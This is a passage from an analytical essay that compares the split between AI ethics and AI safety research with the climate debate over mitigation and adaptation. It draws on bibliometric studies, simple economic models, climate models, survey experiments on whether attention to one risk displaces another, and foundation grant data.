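Another of their tests suggests that the gap is real but modest. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15 per cent of pairs within AI ethics were connected within five links, so an ethics researcher was typically no closer to another ethics researcher than to someone in AI safety.

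### Who writes about whom

Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers ignore each other's work or argue with it, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so its papers came from an existing collection, plus work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, some of it not peer-reviewed.

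They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. They treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes of engagement:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
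| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

A paper in the coexistence mode might argue that a problem concerns both fields without discussing the other field's views on it. A bridging paper might use a method from AI safety to examine whose values a system should follow. A confrontational paper tries to discredit the other side, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control depend on abilities that real systems often lack.

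Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. In AI ethics, 75 per cent of papers never refer to the other field, compared with 60 per cent in AI safety. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. AI safety produced 38 bridging papers and AI ethics produced 21.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score the 3,555 papers from their titles, abstracts and full text. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get. To check the model, they scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes.

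Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. At first it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is only fair to moderate. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are less reassuring because the human judges had seen the model's reasoning before settling on their scores.

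The check also included only 100 of the papers that the model had classed as disengaged. If 1 per cent of all the papers in that class were misclassified, the model missed about 34 papers that belonged in other modes, which is more than the confrontational total. The counts for the rarer modes are therefore uncertain, but disengagement is so common that no plausible error would change the main finding.

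The word "disengagement" can also mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot measure intent. Someone who writes about the internal circuits of a language model has no particular reason to mention biased hiring software, just as an engineer can design a sea wall without discussing carbon prices. A paper that cites the other field in passing also counts as disengaged.

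Most of this silence is probably ordinary specialisation. A research paper usually has to solve one problem, and its author can do that without saying which problems matter more. An open letter or an editorial seeks the attention of governments and the public, so its authors have to say which problems should come first, and this brings the two communities into conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out social media and online forums, where some of the angriest exchanges took place, so their count understates the hostility between the people involved.

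The silence between the two communities may still make the public conflict worse, because researchers who seldom write together or discuss each other's work will know the other community mainly through its most combative statements. An ethics researcher who has read only the extinction statement could easily think safety researchers care about nothing but extinction, and a safety researcher who has read only the replies could think ethics researchers have no answer except ridicule.

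## When two responses to risk compete

A small model shows that one response to a risk can draw effort away from another without anything having gone wrong. People who call a response a distraction usually assume otherwise, but much depends on how the two responses are linked.

### One danger, two responses

Suppose climate change would do damage worth D if nobody responded to it. Mitigation, m, and adaptation, a, each run from 0 (no effort) to 1 (enough to prevent all the damage). Each gets more expensive as effort rises, because people take the cheapest steps first. The total cost to society is

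D(1 − m)(1 − a) + (k/2)(m² + a²)

The first part is the damage that remains. If mitigation prevents half the damage and adaptation prevents half of the rest, a quarter remains. The second part is spending, and a higher k makes both responses more expensive.

A little more mitigation prevents damage at the rate D(1 − a) and increases spending at the rate km. Total cost is lowest where the two rates are equal, so km = D(1 − a), and by the same reasoning ka = D(1 − m). Solving the two equations gives m = a = D/(D + k). With D = 100 and k = 200, m and a are both one third.

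| | Mitigation | Adaptation | Remaining damage | Spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Mitigation only | 1/2 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |

Adaptation does reduce mitigation here, from a half to a third, as climate advocates feared. But society is still better off, with less damage and less spending. Once adaptation prevents a third of the damage, each unit of mitigation prevents only two thirds as much as it did before, so it makes sense to do less of it.

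However, the climate changes more, and the damage before adaptation is 67 instead of 50. The model assumes that adaptation can reduce every kind of damage, so it leaves out things like coral reefs, which would bear the whole increase.

Using both responses is best only because costs rise steeply. If k were below D, it would be cheapest to carry out one response in full and ignore the other.

People often call mitigation and adaptation complementary. *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The first is that society should use both, and do more of both if the danger grows. The two are complementary in this sense in the small model, where raising D to 150 raises each response from 33 to 43 per cent. In the economic sense, two responses are complements if making one cheaper increases the use of the other, and substitutes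 if it reduces it. If k falls to 150 for mitigation alone, the best level of mitigation rises to a half and adaptation falls to a quarter, so the two are substitutes. Ingham and colleagues found the same in most of the models they tried. The exception was a special case in which the cost of adaptation depends on how much mitigation there is.

### When adaptation depends on mitigation

So far the model has assumed that adaptation works equally well however much the climate changes. Suppose instead that it works only if warming is limited, like the port city's wall that can hold back no more than one metre of water. The remaining damage becomes

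D(1 − m)(1 − am)

With no mitigation, adaptation now achieves nothing. With D = 100, a full adaptation effort prevents damage worth 16 when m is 0.2, 25 when m is 0.5, and 16 again when m is 0.8. An extra unit of either response changes the value of the other by D(1 − 2m). This is positive when m is below one half, so the two are complements in that range. Above one half, mitigation has already prevented so much damage that less is left for adaptation to prevent, and they become substitutes again.

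In this version, allowing adaptation doesn't lower the best level of mitigation and raises it only slightly, if at all. If k is 200, the best level is 50 per cent with or without adaptation. If k is 400, allowing adaptation raises it from 25 to 25.6 per cent.

Oreskes and colleagues described this kind of dependence when they warned that less mitigation makes people more likely to face changes they cannot adapt to. In *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, Yohe and Strzepek (2007) found an example in flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. Mitigation makes adaptation better at keeping flood risk tolerable if the climate changes smoothly, but it may make adaptation less productive during some periods if the effects vary over time. In *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer later searched the literature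 and found no other case in which mitigation and adaptation were complements. This is weak evidence against complementarity, because most studies of adaptation had not looked for it.

### Two separate hazards

Now suppose there are two unrelated hazards, with a separate response to each. The remaining damage is

D₁(1 − x) + D₂(1 − y)

An extra unit of x prevents damage worth D₁ whatever y is, so neither effort changes the value of the other. If each hazard would do 100 in damage and k is 200, the best plan prevents half the damage from each and costs 25 per hazard.

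Only a shared budget can make these efforts compete. A funder with 25 to spend on both should give each 12.5, which prevents about 35 per cent of the damage from each hazard. Someone who thinks the second hazard is twice as bad would give it 20 and leave 5 for the first. These two people would disagree about how to divide the money because they disagree about the size of the hazards. For people who think the hazards equally bad, a second donor with another 25 would end the competition. The harms that the AI ethics and AI safety communities worry about may be closer to this case than to the first.

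### What full climate models find

Economists study climate policy with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the climate together over a century or more. One of the best known is William Nordhaus's DICE. He assumed that people would adapt as well as possible and included the effect in the model's damage estimates, so nobody could vary adaptation separately. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009) made adaptation a separate choice in *AD-DICE*.

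AD-DICE multiplies damage by 1 − P, where P is the share that adaptation prevents, just as the small model multiplies it by 1 − a. The cost of adaptation, as a share of world output, is

0.115 × P^3.6

Adaptation becomes about 12 times as expensive when the share of damage it prevents doubles. Preventing 15 per cent of the damage costs around 0.01 per cent of output, and preventing a third costs around 0.2 per cent. Preventing all of it would cost 11.5 per cent, far more than the roughly 1.9 per cent that 2.3°C of warming would destroy without any adaptation.

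De Bruin and colleagues found that the best policy uses both responses, with adaptation preventing 33 per cent of the damage on average. That result comes partly from their assumptions. They chose the numbers in their cost function to reproduce DICE's damage estimates, and required adaptation to prevent between 30 and 80 per cent of the damage when carbon dioxide doubled from its original level.

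In AD-DICE, as in the first version of the small model, allowing adaptation lowers the best level of mitigation. If the world could use only one response, adaptation would be the better choice in AD-DICE. It accounts for most of the reduction in climate damage until about 2100. Mitigation brings few benefits in the first 60 years and more later, so the ranking of the two depends on the discount rate. It also depends on what the model leaves out, such as the irreversible collapse of an ice sheet.

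AD-DICE cannot test the claim that adaptation takes money from mitigation, because it assumes that adaptation pays for itself within the same decade. That assumption is reasonable for air conditioning or a change of crops but not for a sea wall. De Bruin and colleagues also warned that governments that consider only the near future may spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) found that heavy overspending on adaptation can be very harmful because the costs of adaptation rise sharply.

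A much more detailed model, *AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues, 2026), produces similar results. It divides the world into 15 regions and treats sea walls and similar defences as investments that last for decades and gradually wear out. Under current policies, climate change costs about 6 per cent of world output in 2100 without adaptation and less than 2 per cent with the best possible adaptation. But mitigation weakens somewhat with adaptation. Renewable sources supply 32 per cent of energy instead of 40 per cent, and warming by 2100 reaches 2.4°C instead of 2.3°C.

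That apparent benefit depends on governments foreseeing the future perfectly and building every defence worth building, which Amirmoeini and colleagues call an idealised benchmark. Given how little money adaptation has received, governments may relax their emission cuts in expectation of defences that nobody builds.

*Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013) uses another model, AD-WITCH, to find the cheapest way to keep greenhouse gases in the air within a fixed limit. The cheapest plan invests early in mitigation and spends heavily on adaptation a few decades later. The paper concludes that adaptation is no reason to postpone mitigation and calls the two complements. But the fixed limit leaves little room for mitigation to fall. The result is useful to a government that has already committed to a target, but it doesn't show how strict the target should be.

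### Who makes the choice

Before he worked on AD-DICE, Tol had doubted that there was a real choice between mitigation and adaptation. In *Adaptation and Mitigation*, Tol (2003) wrote that models of this kind calculate what a philosopher-queen in control of the whole planet would do. No such ruler exists. National governments decide on mitigation, mainly through their energy and finance ministries, while farmers, water managers and householders do most of the adapting. The two groups also plan over different periods. Tol concluded that governments and researchers should keep the two subjects largely separate.

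The abstract of the version published in 2005, *Adaptation and mitigation*, is milder. It describes adaptation and mitigation as policy substitutes that economists should analyse together, though this is hard because different people do them, in different places and at different times.

Tol made an exception for what he called facilitative adaptation, meaning government action that helps other people adapt, such as creating a market in water rights. Cabinets and parliaments decide on both facilitative adaptation and mitigation, and both need public money. He estimated that for Africa and Latin America, a dollar of development aid would reduce climate harm more than a dollar spent on cutting emissions, but that for Asia it would reduce harm less.

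Tol also reported a calculation of how the Kyoto Protocol would affect malaria deaths caused by climate change in Africa. If the Protocol had no effect on African economies, those deaths would fall by about 4 per cent. But if it slowed growth in rich countries and the slowdown spread to Africa, there would be less money for health care, and the deaths would rise by about 4 per cent. Tol called the numbers very uncertain.

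*AD-DICE*, by de Bruin and colleagues (including Tol himself), responds to the objection that leaders do not control adaptation. It argues that much adaptation is public and that markets are unlikely to provide the rest efficiently, because people lack information and some projects are too big. *Defining response capacity to enhance climate change policy* (Tompkins and Adger, 2005) adds that individuals deal with mitigation and adaptation together, even though governments usually separate them. *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, 2024) predicts that growing damage will force national governments to choose between the two more often.

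Tol's objection is convincing in the case of a mayor, whose sea-wall budget would never have gone towards closing a coal plant abroad. It is much weaker for a development bank or the Green Climate Fund, which pay for both mitigation and adaptation.

### Countries that can protect themselves

A model with a single decision-maker also leaves out a reason to fear adaptation. Economists call mitigation a global public good because every country shares its benefits, whether or not that country has paid for it. A government that can protect its own people through adaptation may do less of the mitigation that would also protect everyone else.

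The first version of the small model can show this. Suppose ten identical countries each face damage of 100, and the climate responds to their average mitigation. A country that acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit of its own emission cuts but the full benefit of its own adaptation.

| | Mitigation | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, each acts alone | 5% | 95.3 |
| No adaptation, all cooperate | 50% | 75.0 |
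| With adaptation, each acts alone | 2.6% | 73.8 |
| With adaptation, all cooperate | 33% | 66.7 |

When countries act alone, adaptation roughly halves their already tiny mitigation but still leaves every country better off. It also cuts the gain from cooperating from about 20 to 7, so governments have less reason to negotiate.

The outcome is worse if only five of the countries can adapt. Those five cut their emissions less, and costs for the other five rise from 95.3 to 96.5. Sea walls that are well worth building elsewhere could similarly harm an atoll that has few ways to protect itself.

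But adaptation can also encourage cooperation. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2018) argue that the fear of weaker incentives to mitigate may be unwarranted. Normally, when some countries cut emissions, the others have less reason to cut theirs. But if countries can also adapt, the others may respond to a safer climate by building fewer defences. This leaves them more exposed to the remaining warming, so they gain more from cutting their own emissions. In the ten-country example, if nine countries raised their mitigation to 50 per cent, the tenth would raise its own from 2.6 to 3.6 per cent. Where this effect is strong enough, Bayramoglu and colleagues find that larger agreements can be stable. Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri (2011), in *Adaptation effectiveness and free-riding incentives in international environmental agreements*, also conclude that more effective adaptation reduces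 the temptation to leave emission cuts to others.

Finus and colleagues are less hopeful about what such agreements would achieve. They call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In their models, a stable agreement is either small or adds little to what countries would have done anyway, except when mitigation and adaptation are complements. They found no estimates of how strongly governments respond to each other's emission cuts when they can also adapt, so it is unknown whether adaptation makes governments more or less willing to cut emissions.

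## Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another

Economists can model how much mitigation a well-informed planner would give up once adaptation became available. Climate advocates feared instead that people who heard about sea walls would relax and stop asking for emission cuts. Researchers have tested this by telling some people about adaptation and then asking everyone whether they support mitigation. Most found that support did not fall, and some found that it rose slightly. But the results differ when people have to divide a fixed sum, as foundations and parliaments usually do.

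### Hearing about adaptation

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one group of people about sea-level rise and how their own community could prepare for it. These people then said they were more willing to reduce their own emissions, for instance by flying less, than people who had not just thought about local adaptation. The first group may also have become more supportive of mitigation in general. Both results held regardless of how strongly people believed in climate change.

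Evans and colleagues thought the questions had made the danger feel closer, which is the risk salience effect. But their comparison group answered no such questions about sea-level rise, so the gain may have come from hearing about sea-level rise rather than from thinking about how to prepare for it. Outside an experiment, people usually hear about the danger and the preparation together, since a mayor who proposes a sea wall has to explain what it is for.

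Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, varied only the stated purpose of a measure. Participants read a news article about an irrigation technology, which was said to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect farms from drought, depending on the version. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the others, and were keener to subsidise the technology. This gain could easily be chance, because it appeared in only one political group and did not appear in a second experiment, about air conditioning in city buildings. The more important result is that neither experiment found the loss of support that advocates had feared.

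In the summer of 2014, researchers tested this question on 800 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read the same short passage about floods, heatwaves and water shortages, then one of four texts about either mitigation or adaptation, by either individuals or the government. The researchers measured six attitudes, including support for mitigation policies and willingness to cut one's own emissions. They also measured moral hazard directly, by asking whether people would care less about mitigation if the government took adaptation measures. On average, all six attitudes were much the same among people who read about adaptation as among those who read about mitigation.

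The average combined different responses from people who were already worried about climate change and people who were not. Among the less worried, those who read about adaptation believed more firmly that climate change was real, were more willing to act and supported mitigation policies more than those who read about mitigation. The more worried tended to respond better to the mitigation texts. Because everyone read about one or the other, the experiment can't show whether the adaptation texts persuaded the less worried or the mitigation texts put them off. The second explanation is plausible, since the less worried responded worst to the text that combined mitigation with government action.

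Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, tested how learning about the costs of adaptation affects support for a gasoline tax. They showed 2,000 Americans an invented newspaper article about the proposed tax. One version warned that failing to cut emissions could end in catastrophe, and the others described the possible costs of adapting. Support was slightly higher among people who read about the costs, and the difference was larger when the costs were more specific.

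This result fits the advocates' fear of moral hazard just as well as it fits the opposite view, though it is often read as evidence against moral hazard. If people treat adaptation as a substitute for mitigation, they should want more mitigation when adaptation looks expensive. By the same reasoning, they might want less if they heard that adaptation was cheap and worked well, but Greenhill and colleagues did not test that message.

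*The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* assumes the opposite, that attention to adaptation makes people less inclined to cut emissions, especially when the adaptation involves green technology. Its three experiments, with 1,500 Chinese university students in 2019, tested which messages would weaken this effect. The British and American results don't support such a general assumption, although new technology may reassure people more than advice to prepare for floods does.

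### From opinions to actions

People can express support in a survey without acting on it, so Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, also recorded what people did afterwards. In early 2023 they surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop. Cover crops store carbon and protect the soil. One group watched a 90-second video presenting cover crops as mitigation, another watched a video presenting them as adaptation, and the rest saw no video.

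The adaptation video raised support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions. Of the farmers who saw it, 75 per cent supported the agreement, compared with 66 per cent of those who saw the mitigation video and 54 per cent of those who saw neither. Only the difference between the adaptation video and no video was statistically clear. The adaptation video also made farmers more concerned about the local effects of climate change, as risk salience would predict. But the gain came mainly from farmers who already favoured the agreement, whereas in Britain the gains had come from people who were not very worried. So it is still unclear who is most likely to respond this way.

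About half of the farmers had told the researchers that they intended to apply for a government subsidy for cover crops that year, but only 16 per cent did, and neither video made any difference. This result cannot settle whether adaptation displaces mitigation, because cover crops serve both, but it shows that survey answers may predict little about behaviour.

The largest experiments concern geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) rather than adaptation. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by blocking some sunlight. It is a closer substitute for emission cuts than a sea wall is, because it would lower temperatures everywhere. If talk of one response weakens support for another, the effect should be easier to find with solar geoengineering than with adaptation.

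For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner bought Facebook advertisements through the page of a large American environmental group. About 340,000 people saw them across three experiments, and each person saw only one version. Merk and Wagner counted how many people "liked" the group or signed up for its newsletter. In the first experiment, in June 2018, presenting solar geoengineering rather than clean technology as part of sensible climate policy made no clear difference. Slightly under 2 per cent of people liked the group's page.

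The 2019 newsletter experiment was less reassuring. Among liberals, 2.06 per cent signed up after seeing an advertisement about cutting emissions, but only 0.89 per cent did after seeing one that described solar geoengineering, warned people not to let it distract them, and asked for the same help with cutting emissions. Advertisements about removing carbon dioxide from the air, which Merk and Wagner tested separately from emission cuts, also did worse among liberals. Moderates reacted similarly, but conservatives showed no clear difference.

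When Merk and Wagner ran the same messages in a campaign for likes, most of these losses disappeared. Moderates even responded better to the warning about solar geoengineering than to the plain message about emissions (3.56 per cent against 2.55 per cent). Merk and Wagner concluded that they had no consistent evidence for moral hazard or its opposite. This conclusion is fair for the three experiments together, but "little effect" understates the result of a message that more than halved newsletter sign-ups among liberals. The warning was also longer and more complicated than the plain message, which may have put people off regardless of what they thought about geoengineering.

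An earlier experiment that Merk and Wagner cite let about 650 participants spend their own money on carbon offsets. Those who learned about solar geoengineering bought more offsets, perhaps because the idea frightened them. The evidence as a whole gives little reason to avoid discussing adaptation in public. But it does not show that people will want as much mitigation once they feel well protected, because hardly any participants in these studies had received actual protection.

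### Dividing ten euros

People can tell a survey that both responses to climate change matter without giving anything up. In November 2023, Heckenhahn and colleagues required a trade-off by giving each of 2,182 Germans €10 to divide between mitigation and adaptation in Germany. Participants had to allocate the whole sum in steps of €1. The researchers turned one in ten of the decisions into real donations to environmental organisations.

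Before dividing the money, most participants read about heatwaves, floods and droughts. Some read about Germany in the current decade, and others about the whole world up to 2100. Each text had two versions, one saying extreme weather might increase slightly and the other saying it might increase drastically.

| What people read about | Given to mitigation | Given to adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany this decade, slight increase | €5.77 | €4.23 |
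| Germany this decade, drastic increase | €5.33 | €4.67 |
| The world to 2100, slight increase | €5.51 | €4.49 |
| The world to 2100, drastic increase | €5.87 | €4.13 |
| No news about extreme weather | €5.30 | €4.70 |

Bad news about Germany's near future shifted about 40 cents to adaptation, and bad news about the world's distant future shifted about the same amount to mitigation. Heckenhahn and colleagues explain this by psychological distance. Adaptation in Germany seems to suit a nearby danger, and mitigation a distant one, because of where and when each helps. The response to the German news came mostly from older participants, and the response to the global news came mostly from younger ones.

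The finding should worry campaigners who stress local damage to win support for emission cuts, because they may be raising support for adaptation, such as sea walls, instead. But as the last row of the table shows, people who read the drastic news about Germany divided their money almost exactly as people who read no such news did, so they put no less into mitigation. The unusual group was the people who read that Germany faced only a slight increase, who put more into mitigation. The group without news had only 188 members and differed somewhat from the others in age and sex, so it is a rough benchmark. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the kind of news affects how people divide their money than that local news reduces support for mitigation.

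Heckenhahn and colleagues also did not test moral hazard, because they varied what people heard about the danger rather than about protection from it. Their experiment therefore bears most directly on the AI dispute, in which critics say that frightening stories about one danger draw attention away from another.

### Why concern can hold while shares change

The opinion surveys and the €10 experiment can both be right. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, surveyed two groups of Europeans (616 and 309 people) and found that those who favoured mitigation also tended to favour adaptation. People favoured the two for similar reasons, such as a belief that climate change is real and dangerous. Anything that strengthens this belief can therefore raise support for both. But when people divide a fixed sum between the two, an extra euro for one has to come from the other.

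Suppose a woman in the port city rates the importance of mitigation at 8 out of 10 and of adaptation at 6. After reading about a flood, she raises both ratings, but raises adaptation's more. If she divides €10 in proportion to her ratings, she now gives less to mitigation than she would have before, even though her rating of it has risen.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of mitigation | 8 | 8.5 |
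| Importance of adaptation | 6 | 8 |
| Money for mitigation | €5.71 | €5.15 |
| Money for adaptation | €4.29 | €4.85 |

She could truthfully tell an opinion survey that she cares more about mitigation than before, even though her donation records would show that she gave it less. If the flood also persuaded her to give €12 instead of €10, mitigation would receive €6.18 and lose nothing. In this example, her total giving has to rise by only about 11 per cent to make up for the smaller share.

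A finding that people stay concerned about one risk after hearing about another doesn't show that the first risk will keep its funding. That depends on whether the news increases total funding, and few experiments let the total change.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the distraction claim about AI. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. A control group read no headlines. Each of the other groups read five, with short opening texts, about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the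 writing style the same across topics.

As expected, people who read the headlines about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim is right, they should also have taken immediate harms less seriously. The next table shows how their ratings of immediate harms changed. The adjusted p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

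| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

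Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the one in Study 1 is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Critics of AI safety would have predicted this fall. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program less serious by comparison, even if they think it no less likely.

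In Study 3, more people answered the same question, and the fall in perceived impact did not recur. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is wide enough to allow a small fall but not one as large as in Study 2. The studies also differed in that each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, while everyone in Study 3 rated all of them, and half of the people in Study 2 were British. Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent distraction. But a small contrast effect on how serious present harms seem remains possible, and no independent replication appears to exist that could settle the question.

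The impact scale may also be too coarse to detect a change in priorities. Participants in Study 3 rated existential catastrophe and immediate harms as about equally significant if they occurred. Few people can believe that human extinction would be no worse than widespread misinformation, so participants probably gave a high score to anything that sounded bad. That left little room to show that one harm mattered more to them than another.

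Participants also saw the headlines only once and answered questions straight afterwards. Months of coverage might have a different effect. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may also replace one about face recognition. The control group read nothing about AI, so comparing the extinction group with it doesn't measure the effect of losing the face recognition story. An editor choosing between the two stories would learn more from comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms.

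Blake Richards and three other researchers suggested in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society can end up focused on the same subject. An experiment in which each person reads alone cannot detect this effect. Emma Hoes made a suitably limited claim when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

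### Making people choose between AI risks

No published AI experiment seems to have copied the German design by having people read about either present harms or catastrophic risks and then divide a fixed sum between the two. Hoes and Gilardi came closest in their first two studies, where they asked people to rank outcomes as well as rate them, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings.

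Some surveys do make respondents choose between risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent of the experts, followed by the concentration of power with 24 per cent. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities each got about 22 per cent. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent, and even the leading risk got only about twice that.

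The list does not divide cleanly between AI ethics and AI safety, and neither community's concerns crowded out the other's. But the researchers did not vary what the experts read beforehand, so the survey cannot show whether attention to one risk kept another off the list. Choosing top concerns did give different results from rating severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. One possible reason is that only experts in each risk rated its severity, whereas all the experts took part in choosing the top concerns.

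The difference between belief and priority is much larger among voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

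This is awkward for both sides of the dispute. If fear of extinction rarely changes what voters put first, it probably does little to push bias or surveillance down their list of priorities, but it also gives politicians little reason to act on those problems. However, the poll covers only one point in time, and because it measured priorities among all political issues, it can't show how the same voters would divide their concern among AI risks.

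### Funders and legislators

When Joy Buolamwini made the charge of distraction in October 2023, she said that treating existing harms as less important than hypothetical ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. She was not talking mainly about public opinion, and surveys of the public cannot test whether resources or legislators' attention have shifted.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, goes through the distraction argument step by step and finds its claims largely unsupported. It notes that politicians still need to win elections and companies still need to protect their brands, so both have reasons to deal with today's problems. One example it gives is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who acted on present-day AI problems while being critical of proposals about future risks. The paper also draws on a check by Erich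 Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

Grunewald examined this question in late 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. He noted that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although warnings about extinction had been prominent for half a year. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on workers' rights, faked images and transparency.

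Grunewald accepted, however, that the international AI Safety Summit held by the United Kingdom in November 2023 was some evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that existing international and national processes were better suited to harms such as bias. That is a reasonable division of labour if those processes have enough time and authority. But a summit has a fixed number of hours, just as the German participants had a fixed number of euros, so more time for existential risk left less for other harms.

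Grunewald also found that Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after the warnings of spring 2023, and that several prominent critics of AI safety gained Twitter followers faster than before. He then used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and to reduce searches for copyright.

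His figures also show a small loss of searches for "AI ethics" itself, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which he leaves out of his summary. The effect is weak, and he admitted that the model was not accurate, since other events could have driven both kinds of search. The increase in total searches is better established, but some attention could still have been diverted. If interest in AI as a whole was growing, interest in ethics could have risen by less than it would have without the warnings.

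Grunewald collected data on grants from two large foundations to three AI ethics organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much a year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI, but did not say by when.

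These grants make a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a slower decline, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant and may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. Three well-known organisations may also have done better than the rest of the field.

AI safety depended on a different donor, Open Philanthropy. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch reported went to a whole field, so it is not directly comparable with the grants on Grunewald's list, which went to single organisations. But if Ford and MacArthur mostly paid for AI ethics while Open Philanthropy mostly paid for AI safety, a large grant from one of them took nothing directly from the other field. Any diversion would then have to come from donors new to AI who were still choosing between the two fields, or from a foundation that switched from one to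 the other.

Researchers cannot identify those donors from total spending figures. A better test would be to follow the same foundations over several years and record which proposals they turned down as well as which they funded. Researchers could also ask new donors what they would have supported if they had never heard about existential risk, although people cannot always judge that reliably. Public money is harder to sort, because a government grant for testing AI models may pay for work on both discrimination and loss of control.

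It is even harder to tell whether one risk draws legislators' time and talented graduates away from another. A count of bills would miss those that nobody had time to draft. Someone who joins an alignment team might otherwise have studied algorithmic bias, or worked at a bank.

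## Where the climate comparison fits and where it fails

The obvious way to compare the climate and AI disputes is to pair AI ethics with adaptation and AI safety with mitigation. A less familiar pairing lies within AI policy, where controlling which systems companies build corresponds to mitigation and preparing society for those systems corresponds to adaptation.

### AI ethics as adaptation

AI ethics deals mostly with harm that has already begun, while AI safety tries to prevent harm that could one day reach everyone. A family whose house floods and a man arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match are identifiable victims, but nobody can name the people whom emission cuts or alignment research will save. Both disputes also raise questions of justice, because atoll states suffer from emissions that came mostly from other countries, and people refused a loan by an algorithm had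 no say in its design. Supporters of emission cuts and of alignment research more often appeal to the total harm avoided, including harm to later generations.

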